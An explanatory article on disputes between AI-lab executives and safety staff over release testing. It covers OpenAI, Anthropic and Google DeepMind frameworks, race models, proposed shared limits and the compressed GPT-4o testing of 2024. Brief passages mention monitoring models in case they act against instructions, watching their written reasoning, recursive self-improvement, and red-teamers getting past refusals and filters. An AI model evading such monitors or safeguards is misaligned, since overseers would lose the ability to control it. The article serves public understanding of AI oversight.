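# Safety conflicts inside AI labs: disputes between executives and safety staff over release dates and testing

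## How a model is cleared for release and who can stop it

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one for dangerous behaviour before they release it. Safety staff, whose job is to find, measure or reduce the harm a model could do, run the tests. Executives set the launch date. A safety conflict is a disagreement between safety staff and executives over whether or when the company may train, use or release a model, or which tests it must run first. Most public evidence about such conflicts concerns OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI publishes rules for clearing a model, as do Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini.

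AI companies largely write their own rules for releasing models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53, a California transparency law in force since January 2026, relies on companies to design their risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Each company publishes a safety framework that lists the dangers it tests for and what it must do at each level of danger. A threshold is a level of dangerous capability, set in advance, that triggers stricter safeguards or a halt. A release gate is a point that a model may not pass until a named person or body approves it.

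### From the end of training to launch

A newly trained model can do little more than continue a text. Further rounds of training, called post-training, turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Each round produces a saved copy called a checkpoint, and one of these becomes the product.

At OpenAI, the next steps for a model depend on the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Version 2 dates from April 2025. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising it. Under version 2, staff first check whether the framework covers the model. It covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already dealt with. This includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and any AI agent for use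 only inside the company that substantially advances what such systems can do.

The next step is evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. OpenAI runs automated evaluations for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The testers use a variant of the model that almost never refuses, along with the best supporting software they have, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. Each of the three areas has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives meaningful help to a novice trying to make a known biological or chemical threat. One way to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

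Because automated scores are only proxies, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal leaders, can ask for deeper study through laboratory experiments, assessments by outside evaluators, or red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully. More than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to GPT-4o for several months before its launch, according to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).

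The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. If the group finds that the model has crossed a threshold, the company must show that its safeguards reduce the risk enough. To guard against malicious users, it can train the model to refuse, monitor accounts or give access only to trusted customers. It can also limit the model's permissions and monitor its actions in case the model itself acts contrary to instructions. A Safeguards Report lists, for each route to severe harm, the safeguard meant to block it, the evidence that the safeguard works and the risk that remains. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose additions.

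OpenAI's leadership decides whether to release a model. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to explain how the company's practices meet Californian and European law, also commits the company to recording why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could invalidate that reasoning. At launch, OpenAI publishes a system card, which reports the model's safety tests and their results.

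OpenAI's model Astra went through part of this procedure publicly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks and several evaluations later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the first OpenAI model to reach it. At that level, version 2 of the framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI described tighter security for its research environments and wider monitoring of its models' written reasoning. Constantin put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%, which is large enough that the test result also matters to many people who have never worked on safety.

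A model can also do damage before launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, assigns separate safeguards to research, internal deployment (use of a model inside the company that made it) and release. Safety staff may object at any of these stages.

### Why an early test may not cover the final version

Developers keep changing a model while others test it. The GPT-4o red-teamers worked on snapshots from different stages of training and safety work. If an early snapshot refused to explain how to culture a pathogen, a later one might respond differently, because another round of fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, can weaken or strengthen the refusal. OpenAI acknowledges this and says that risk scores may need continual checking.

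A model's capabilities can also change. A model that failed to plan a cyberattack in March might succeed in May because it has had more training, or because someone has built better tools around the same model. OpenAI therefore treats any single measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do. Late changes to safeguards are another problem. If the product team adds a filter in the last week before release, the earlier tests don't show whether attackers can get around it.

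Testing every checkpoint in full would deal with most of this, but nobody could then rely on a launch date. The companies instead retest selectively. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff check various checkpoints for material changes in capability. A later version gets a full new assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or much better performance, and the company also believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. OpenAI's framework covers incremental updates that bring an unexpectedly significant jump in capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a Risk Report every three to six months rather than for each release, with a separate analysis when the company launches a significantly more capable model.

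The company itself decides what counts as "meaningful" or "significant" under these rules. A tester who thinks last month's results no longer hold has to convince the company that the word applies before she gets more time.

### Who recommends, who decides and who can reverse the decision

At all three companies specialists prepare the case and senior people decide it. The companies differ more in what stands above the decision.

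| Company | Who prepares or recommends | Who decides | Who stands above the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | The board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a launch |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose approval is necessary in one situation |
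| Google DeepMind | Expert reviewers | Launch Review forum | No body named in the framework |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes few final decisions. It decides whether the framework covers a model in doubtful cases, and it approves the threat descriptions on which the tests are based. For launches, it only makes recommendations, which leadership can reject, and OpenAI expects the group to make them "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* reports that the chief executive appointed the group's members for one-year terms under the company's first framework.

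The Safety and Security Committee is the check on OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI turned it into an independent board committee led by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that the committee can delay a launch over safety concerns. It now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit parent, and its remit extends to the for-profit company. However, company leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations, so its power to delay depends in part on information from the people whose decision it reviews. Any employee may report a suspected breach of the framework, or ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation. For certain releases, OpenAI also needed approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with Microsoft.

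At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, jointly make the final decision on the risk assessment and any plans that follow from it. The policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, normally learn of the decision after the approval. Their consent is required when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because other developers' models already pose much of it.

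Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches anonymously and can take complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if safeguards were not ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In the current version, it promises to delay only in certain competitive situations, though it may still choose to delay in others.

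Google DeepMind's framework is the vaguest of the three on this point. It permits an external release of a model above a threshold only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. Its governance section is three sentences long, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls it thin. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) identifies Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. The report also describes a council of senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which advises on long-term questions but does not clear launches. The framework lets the governance function accept the risk of a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, without a full capability assessment.

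Outside evaluators have recently become more involved in the process. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes on-site examinations of the company's models, safeguards and monitoring by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocol includes a procedure for disputes. Under version 2 of the framework, leadership still makes the launch decision, so an OpenAI executive who hears the advisory group's objection and launches anyway has not, by that alone, broken the company's rules.

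### Five forms of safety conflict

Staff at AI companies also argue with managers about research direction, military customers and pay, and some of them resign over it. These disputes become safety conflicts when they involve the clearance of a particular model. An engineer who resigns because her employer sells to an army is in a safety conflict if she objects that the army will receive a version nobody has tested for the job, but not if she objects only to the customer. Similarly, a dispute over a shortage of computing power for long-term safety research is about research direction until the shortage prevents a test that the framework calls for.

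A hypothetical release shows how the forms differ. A company plans to launch a model called Heron on 1 June. The company's rules require four weeks of testing for biological weapons risks, then approval from a review board. The law requires a public safety report at launch.

In April a competitor announces a similar product, and Heron's launch moves up by three weeks. The safety staff run every test on the list in one week, with far fewer hours of red-teaming, and the review board approves the result. This is *shortened testing*, which means running the required tests with less time or depth than planned. The paperwork is complete, but the staff and the executives disagree about how far it can be relied on.

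Suppose instead that the staff get their four weeks. The lead tester finds that a patient user can get Heron to correct a faulty recipe for a toxin, and she writes to the chief executive that the launch should wait. He reads the message and launches on 1 June. *Overruling* means that the person who decides releases a product despite knowing of a test result or a reviewer's objection. If a middle manager had failed to pass on the warning, the company would have had a reporting failure rather than overruling, and that calls for a different remedy.

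If the product team switches Heron on for users in one country in May, as a trial, without sending the file to the review board, that is *bypassing*, which means releasing a product without the review that the rules require. It counts as bypassing even if the board would have approved Heron in an afternoon.

A model can also avoid board review without anyone openly breaking a rule. For example, a manager could classify Heron as an update of last year's model when the rules require review only for new models. *Scoping out* means avoiding a rule by declaring that a model or a change does not fall under it. Sometimes the declaration is correct. If Heron is last year's model with a new voice, a full review would waste time. An outsider needs technical facts about the model to judge whether the declaration is correct, and the company usually holds them. The power to decide doubtful cases, which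 OpenAI gives to its advisory group, is therefore important.

Finally, Heron launches on schedule after full tests and a unanimous vote, but the company does not publish the safety report. This is a *breach of law*, a failure to complete a test, publish a report or keep a promise that the law makes compulsory. A regulator or court judges it by a standard set outside the company. It can happen without any internal disagreement, and so without a safety conflict. It can also accompany any of the other forms. If the law binds a company to its published framework, the missing weeks of testing may also be unlawful.

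Real cases often combine several forms, and a company has one more option, which is to change the rule before the launch.

### How far to trust the evidence

Companies make most of these decisions in private, so the reliability of an account depends heavily on its source. A company's own admission is the strongest evidence, since the company had good reason to keep quiet. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its policy. In the October 2024 entry, it acknowledged that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, but said the lapses posed minimal risk. The admission is strong evidence that the lapses occurred, but the claim about risk is weaker evidence because the company was assessing itself.

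Sworn testimony ranks next. A witness who lies risks prosecution, and opposing lawyers can test the account, although memory fades and many witnesses have a stake in the outcome. Internal documents rank just below testimony. People usually wrote them before they knew there would be a dispute, but a leaked message often lacks the reply. Documents can rank above testimony when they date from the events in question, because an email from the week of a launch is a better guide to that week than a recollection years later.

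Allegations in a lawsuit carry less weight. Lawyers need some factual basis to file them and the defendant has to respond, but they are only one side's case until a court has weighed the evidence. People who give named accounts, in interviews or resignation letters, put their reputations at risk, but no formal procedure tests their claims. Anonymous accounts carry the least weight because readers cannot judge what the speaker was in a position to see. Still, several independent anonymous accounts that agree may be stronger evidence than a single named one.

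Press reports can contain any of these, and companies often contest them. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the account, then added an update with OpenAI's denial. Neither the report nor the denial proves whether OpenAI disbanded the team.

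The record is skewed toward disputes that became public. A tester who asks for four weeks, accepts two and finds nothing alarming has no reason to call a journalist or a lawyer. Another expects a refusal and never asks for more time. Compromises of this kind may be the most common outcome, but they go unrecorded. Delays that executives granted without a fight are nearly as hard to find, so the record also misses cases in which the process worked.

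OpenAI is the best documented of the companies because trials have made its executives' testimony and internal messages public, and leaks have added more. Its longer list of known conflicts does not establish a higher rate of them. Published rules also affect how many conflicts become known. Outsiders can catch a company skipping a review only if they know the review was due, and a framework that refers to an unnamed "governance function" gives them little to check.

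## Why delay looks different to executives and to safety staff

Suppose the staff testing Heron, the hypothetical model due to launch on 1 June, ask for one more week. The week will cost the company an amount d, mostly in lost sales. There is a probability p that the extra testing will find and fix a defect that would otherwise do harm h. The company would bear only a share s of that harm, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers, and other people would bear the rest. A company that counts only its own money launches without the extra week when

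d > p × h × s

In an invented example, a one-week delay costs the company $20 million, and the extra testing has a 1% chance (p) of preventing $10 billion of harm. The testing then prevents an expected $100 million of harm, five times its cost. But if the company bears only 10% of the harm, the delay saves it an expected $10 million, so it launches. It would wait only if it bore more than 20%.

Suppose instead that the company bears all of the harm, but the executive puts p at 0.1%. A week's delay again saves the company an expected $10 million, and the company again launches. This executive thinks the tester's report is wrong, while the one whose company bears a tenth of the harm may agree with all of it. An outsider can't tell from the launch alone whether the executive disagreed with the report.

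Honest people can easily differ by a factor of ten over p, because it is the product of several guesses. The tester might reach 1% by assuming a 10% chance that Heron has the defect, a 20% chance that another week of testing would expose it and a 50% chance that staff could then fix it. An executive who accepts the first and last figures but puts the chance of exposing the defect at only 2% gets 0.1%. He agrees with her about how dangerous Heron is, and doubts only that more testing would help. A clean test result won't settle the matter, because it sets only a lower bound on what Heron can do. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) includes this limitation in a formal model.

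The same arithmetic applies to how long testing should last. If p starts at 1% and halves with each week of testing, the first three weeks prevent expected harm of $100 million, $50 million and $25 million. The fourth prevents $12.5 million, so it isn't worth $20 million to anyone. A tester who asks for a fourth week is asking for too much, but she has her own reasons to ask, because colleagues will blame her for a defect she missed and probably not for the lost sales.

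### Telling self-interest from honest disagreement

An executive's motive can't be inferred from a launch alone, so it helps to see how he reacts when one of the quantities changes. Suppose a new test persuades everyone that p is 1%. An executive who had honestly doubted the danger now expects a week's delay to prevent $100 million of harm, so he waits. A self-interested executive whose company bears a tenth of the harm still expects the delay to save the company only $10 million, so he launches. If instead a court makes the company pay for all of the harm, the self-interested executive waits and the doubter launches as before.

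A change in the cost of waiting is much less informative, because both executives will wait if a rival postpones its product and a week's delay now costs Heron's maker only $5 million.

A company's past decisions can also help explain why its executives oppose a delay. If it routinely holds back products over a small chance of losing its own trade secrets, yet launches despite a similar chance of equal harm to strangers, that suggests self-interest. If it launches despite both kinds of warning, its executives may distrust their testers. The testers' record matters too. If extra weeks of testing have exposed a serious defect once in a hundred tries, an estimate of 0.1% is hard to defend.

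The best evidence of an executive's motives is a risk estimate that the executive wrote down, with reasons, before the launch. OpenAI's commitment to record why it considers a remaining risk acceptable could produce such evidence, if outsiders eventually see the record. A record would also help when motives are mixed, because people who gain from a low estimate tend to find low estimates convincing. An estimate that drops as the launch date approaches, with no new test results, suggests that the wish to launch has influenced it.

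### How rivals raise the cost of waiting

A customer who wants Heron this week will probably still want it next week, unless a competitor launches in between. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how this kind of competition affects safety, and many later papers build on it.

In their model, n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of precaution v between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). A team's score is its capability minus v, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability v and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a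 disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Every team then chooses the same level of precautions, v, and wins with probability 1/n. If one team reduces its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth v × e more to the team than letting a rival win, so the team gains εve/μ. But it also adds a risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of races it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when v = μ/(en). If μ is at least as large as en, no team has a reason to start reducing its precautions.

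Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, since each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. But they can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability, because the weak teams are the ones that cut precautions, and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field. With μ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%.

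Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks. When every team's capability is public, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead without falling behind, so two evenly matched teams take almost none.

In this model, the teams agree on the size of the risk, and all of them would lose everything in a disaster. They still cut precautions because each fears losing to another. An executive in that position could share the safety staff's estimate of the danger, stand to lose as much as they do, and still refuse the extra week.

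The finding about information depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model two competing states and let luck play a part, so a lead only improves the odds of winning. How much it improves them depends on a parameter they call decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 1, a one-point lead wins 73% of the time; at 5, it wins 99%. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less hard. AI companies probably resemble this version more closely, because they release one model after another and a company that loses one round can be ahead a few months later.

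Other extensions change what the competitors stand to lose. In *To regulate or not* (2019), development takes many rounds. Careful developers spend more and move more slowly, while careless ones risk a setback that affects only them. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), governments choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. That model treats losing the race and suffering a catastrophe as separate harms. If catastrophe is bad enough compared with losing, even a purely selfish government can prefer the pause.

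People behave somewhat like the racers in these models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a game where a safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately, but each one raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

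Both hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance failed. Players facing a 90% maximum were no more careful than those facing 60%, and a player's general appetite for risk didn't predict unsafe moves. But players tended to answer an opponent's unsafe move with one of their own. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, though this result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The last two findings came from exploring the data, and the players were not running companies. Still, some safety frameworks in the industry similarly contain clauses that relax safeguards when a rival does.

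### The case for releasing early

Executives have good arguments for launching early that don't depend on greed or fear of rivals. One is that real use reveals faults that tests miss. For example, a fault might appear once in ten million conversations. Fifty testers who each hold 100 conversations a day produce 35,000 in a week, so they have about a 1 in 300 chance of seeing it. Customers who hold 30 million conversations a day will very probably run into it on the first day.

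OpenAI has long held that the best way to make its technology safe is to put it in many people's hands, where its flaws will quickly show, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). In May 2024, after Jan Leike resigned from a senior safety post, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman made a related argument. They wrote that there was "no proven playbook" for developing very capable AI and that empirical understanding could help guide the way, in a statement quoted in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*.

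Delay also deprives users of benefits, which the calculation for Heron left out. If a week of using the product is worth $90 million to them, on top of the company's $20 million, waiting that week costs society $110 million and prevents only $100 million of harm. Launching early is then better for society as well as for the company. Delay can also reduce safety, since a model that finds flaws in software helps the people who repair them. OpenAI has argued more broadly that the future will be safer if power is widely distributed and more people can help build resilience.

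The remaining argument against delay is that a careful company that falls behind loses customers, researchers and some of its influence over industry standards. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. If so, it matters who those people are. Suppose a careful company's model carries a 1% risk of serious harm and its rival's carries 3%. Skipping a week of tests might raise the careful company's risk to 2%, but if that keeps the rival's model off the market, the public faces less risk overall.

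Safety staff can answer each of these points. Learning from use works when faults show themselves quickly and the company can undo the damage. It does not work for a model that helps someone culture a pathogen, because withdrawing the model does not take back the instructions it gave. Random conversations are also a poor guide to what testers can do, since red-teamers search for faults deliberately, and an attacker who finds one first has no reason to report it.

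A company can often get the benefits of releasing a model without a full launch. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted general access to the model and set up a programme to help defenders patch the affected systems. A company learns less from a limited release like this than it would from a public one, but the release reaches many of the people with the most urgent need.

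The careful company's early launch helps only if it displaces the rival's model. If the rival launches two weeks later anyway, the public faces both the 2% risk and the 3% risk. Each company can also believe that it is the careful one. Influence is valuable for safety only if the company eventually uses it to slow down, but the reason for not slowing down today will usually be just as good next year. Axios reported Leike's complaint that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

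*Against racing to AGI* (2025) compares the most capable system a developer has built with the most capable system it can handle safely. Testing can show when the first is about to exceed the second, but the warning does little good unless the developer is willing to stop. Racing makes developers less willing to stop, and it leaves researchers less time to study systems at each level of capability before more capable ones replace them.

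The executives therefore have the better argument about harms that are common, visible and easy to correct, such as insulting replies or faulty code, while the staff have the better one about rare and irreversible harms. Most models carry some risk of both. For some of the gravest risks, a launch date is the wrong deadline, because staff also worry about models that the company hasn't released.

### Proposals for shared limits

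If much of the cost of waiting comes from losing business to rivals, an agreement that also binds those rivals could remove that part of the cost. Suppose Heron would lose $20 million by waiting, $15 million of it to competitors who launch during the extra week. If a shared limit makes them wait too, Heron's cost falls to $5 million. The week saves the company an expected $10 million whether its executive is self-interested or sceptical, so in both cases it now waits, without anyone's motives or beliefs having to change.

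By autumn 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies were asking for a slower pace of development. The four biggest labs endorsed one within nine hours of one another on 12 September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Specific proposals came in November, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits with perplexity as a shared measure, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

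Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Under Pachocki's plan, each company would commit not to go below a given score until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a matching milestone.

Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Passing each limit would require proof of adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported their argument that cautious companies fall behind without shared rules. OpenAI said it had paused training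 and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". However, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those details, each company still has to guess whether its rivals will wait, and must again consider the $15 million when it decides.

On the same day, Amodei announced steps that Anthropic would take alone. It would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, in order to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human involvement. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Anthropic also moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, mainly to improve its security and the model's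 alignment. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days. A race model would predict this difference, because a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals each day, so it will accept a much longer wait if they must wait too.

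The companies also disagree about what to measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published his company's figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on perplexity. The score describes a model after pretraining, when it has learned to predict text. It does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage when the model learns skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. A company could therefore stay under the limit while further reinforcement learning made its models much more dangerous.

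In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider a cap on the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. A company could try to escape the cap by relabelling that work as safety research or product development, which would be scoping out on an industry-wide scale. They therefore prefer a definition that wrongly counts some harmless work over one that misses capability work.

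Publishing scores lets each company see how close its rivals are. In the original race model, this knowledge makes a close race more dangerous, but in the version by Emery-Xu and colleagues it usually makes the race safer. Binding limits would make the difference matter less, because a company that learned it was slightly behind could not exceed the limits to catch up.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

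Many observers suspect the motives behind these appeals. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, Burke asked what the companies stood to gain and noted that they also sought to shape how AI is controlled. Executives have voiced the same suspicion about one another. Ding (2026) recounts in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that after Anthropic's announcement about Mythos, Altman called its presentation "fear-based marketing".

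Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects claims that AI companies warn of danger to advertise their products, distract the public from present harms, or encourage rules that only large firms can meet. He points out that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts outside the industry are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10% or higher.

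This is good evidence that the leaders believe what they say, but weaker evidence for the rules they propose, because a sincere executive can still prefer rules that suit his company. It is also unclear how much speaking out hurts a company commercially. Parekh relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its waiting period. One morning's trading proves little, but if investors welcome a delay, it costs the company less than the lost weeks would suggest.

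In Ding's own model, such rewards matter even when a warning is true. A laboratory that reports a dangerous capability helps defenders prepare, but it also hints to competitors that it has made progress, and they may speed up in response. If the laboratory's only reward for a warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, it will issue one only when that reduces the overall risk. If it also gains something else, such as a subsidy, it may issue a warning even when that doesn't reduce the overall risk.

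## Running the tests in less time

Suppose Heron gives usable help with a toxin once in every 1,000 determined attempts. A tester who makes n independent attempts will see the failure at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ

With 3,000 attempts, the staff have about a 95% chance of finding the problem. If the schedule leaves time for only 300, the chance drops to about 26%, so roughly three times in four they will find nothing and report a clean result.

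A short test that finds no failures is also weaker evidence of safety than a long one. When n attempts produce no failures, the staff can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 attempts and 1 in 100 after 300. An executive would read "no failures observed" in the report on either test, but if attackers later made 50,000 attempts, about 50 could succeed at the first rate and about 500 at the second.

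These figures assume that the attempts are independent of one another. The staff may learn little more from 3,000 rewordings of ten basic requests than from the ten requests themselves. If they find the fault and retrain Heron, they also need another 3,000 clean attempts to show that the rate has fallen below 1 in 1,000, and they have less time before the launch to run them.

### Which tests lose the most

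A fixed set of automatically scored questions can be run on a short schedule with little loss, because twice as many computers finish it in half the time. Expert red-teaming is much harder to speed up. A virologist spends her first days learning how the model responds, and her attack on the fifth day builds on what failed on the fourth, so five virologists working for one day each can't replace her. Someone who tested GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, said that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025).

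Some tests require staff to train a special version of the model. To learn what a well-funded group could do with Heron after fine-tuning it on virology, staff must assemble the data, train a copy of the model and have experts judge its answers. These steps must be done in order, so extra staff save little time.

Repeat tests on the final version come last, so earlier delays leave less time for them. If training finishes four days late and the launch date stays fixed, testers have four fewer days to run them.

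### The GPT-4o launch of May 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. In July, the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the framework's evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. The Post cited three anonymous sources who feared retaliation, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

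OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the launch had been stressful but that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process". She said it had tested extensively and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. A member of the preparedness team, also anonymous, gave the Post a more detailed defence. He had seen in April that time would be short, and had agreed with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the tests found anything alarming. The team rehearsed for weeks and had evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results. He maintained that a week was enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed"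 and that the team had told itself not to do it again. Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

The fallback plan makes the party look less damning, since OpenAI expected to launch some version of GPT-4o whatever the test results. But the plan could protect users only from problems that staff found within the week.

Testing also extended beyond that week. OpenAI says outside red-teamers worked on GPT-4o from early March until late June. However, only ten people took part in the first phase, which tested early checkpoints, and about six weeks of the work came after the launch.

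According to Beebom's summary of a September 2024 Wall Street Journal article, researchers had nine days for GPT-4o's safety evaluations, worked 20 hours a day and had no time to double-check their results. Tests after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's standard for persuasion (its ability to change people's beliefs or get them to act), a problem the researchers may have missed because of the hurry.

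Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) confirmed parts of this account with several sources of their own in the Fortune article *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*. One source said safety teams had pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches for them, but this time she said the date could not change. Google was due to present its own AI products on 14 May, and OpenAI wanted to go first. When GPT-4o launched, staff had not entirely finished or verified the tests, though their preliminary view was that it was safe. The later persuasion result suggested a "high" risk, and OpenAI had said it would not release a model with that rating. OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card* gives the official persuasion rating as borderline medium.

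OpenAI told Fortune that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. It attributed the higher persuasion scores to a flaw in the later tests, and said that safe use by hundreds of millions of people gave it confidence in the original rating. The later tests may well have been flawed, but with another week the staff could have rerun the persuasion test before the launch and found out whether the model or the test was at fault. Safe use is weak evidence about persuasion, because people whose opinions a chatbot has shifted have no reason to notice or complain.

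OpenAI clearly compressed its testing of GPT-4o, since its own representative admitted it. Anonymous sources and the company still disagree about whether the model crossed the persuasion threshold. In either account, OpenAI shortened the testing but did not overrule a persuasion result, because nobody had one when the company launched the model.

### From months to days

The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported renewed complaints in April 2025. Eight people, a mix of OpenAI staff and outside testers, said they had days for evaluations that once took months. Testers had six months for GPT-4 but days for o3, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One person involved in testing o3 called the haste "reckless", in a passage that Outsource Accelerator quoted.

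The comparison with GPT-4 probably overstates the loss of testing time. A team that tests for help with biological weapons for the first time has to invent the tests, but it can reuse them two years later. Still, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, made a similar complaint under its own name. It said it had "relatively little time" with o3, less than it had with the earlier model o1, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*.

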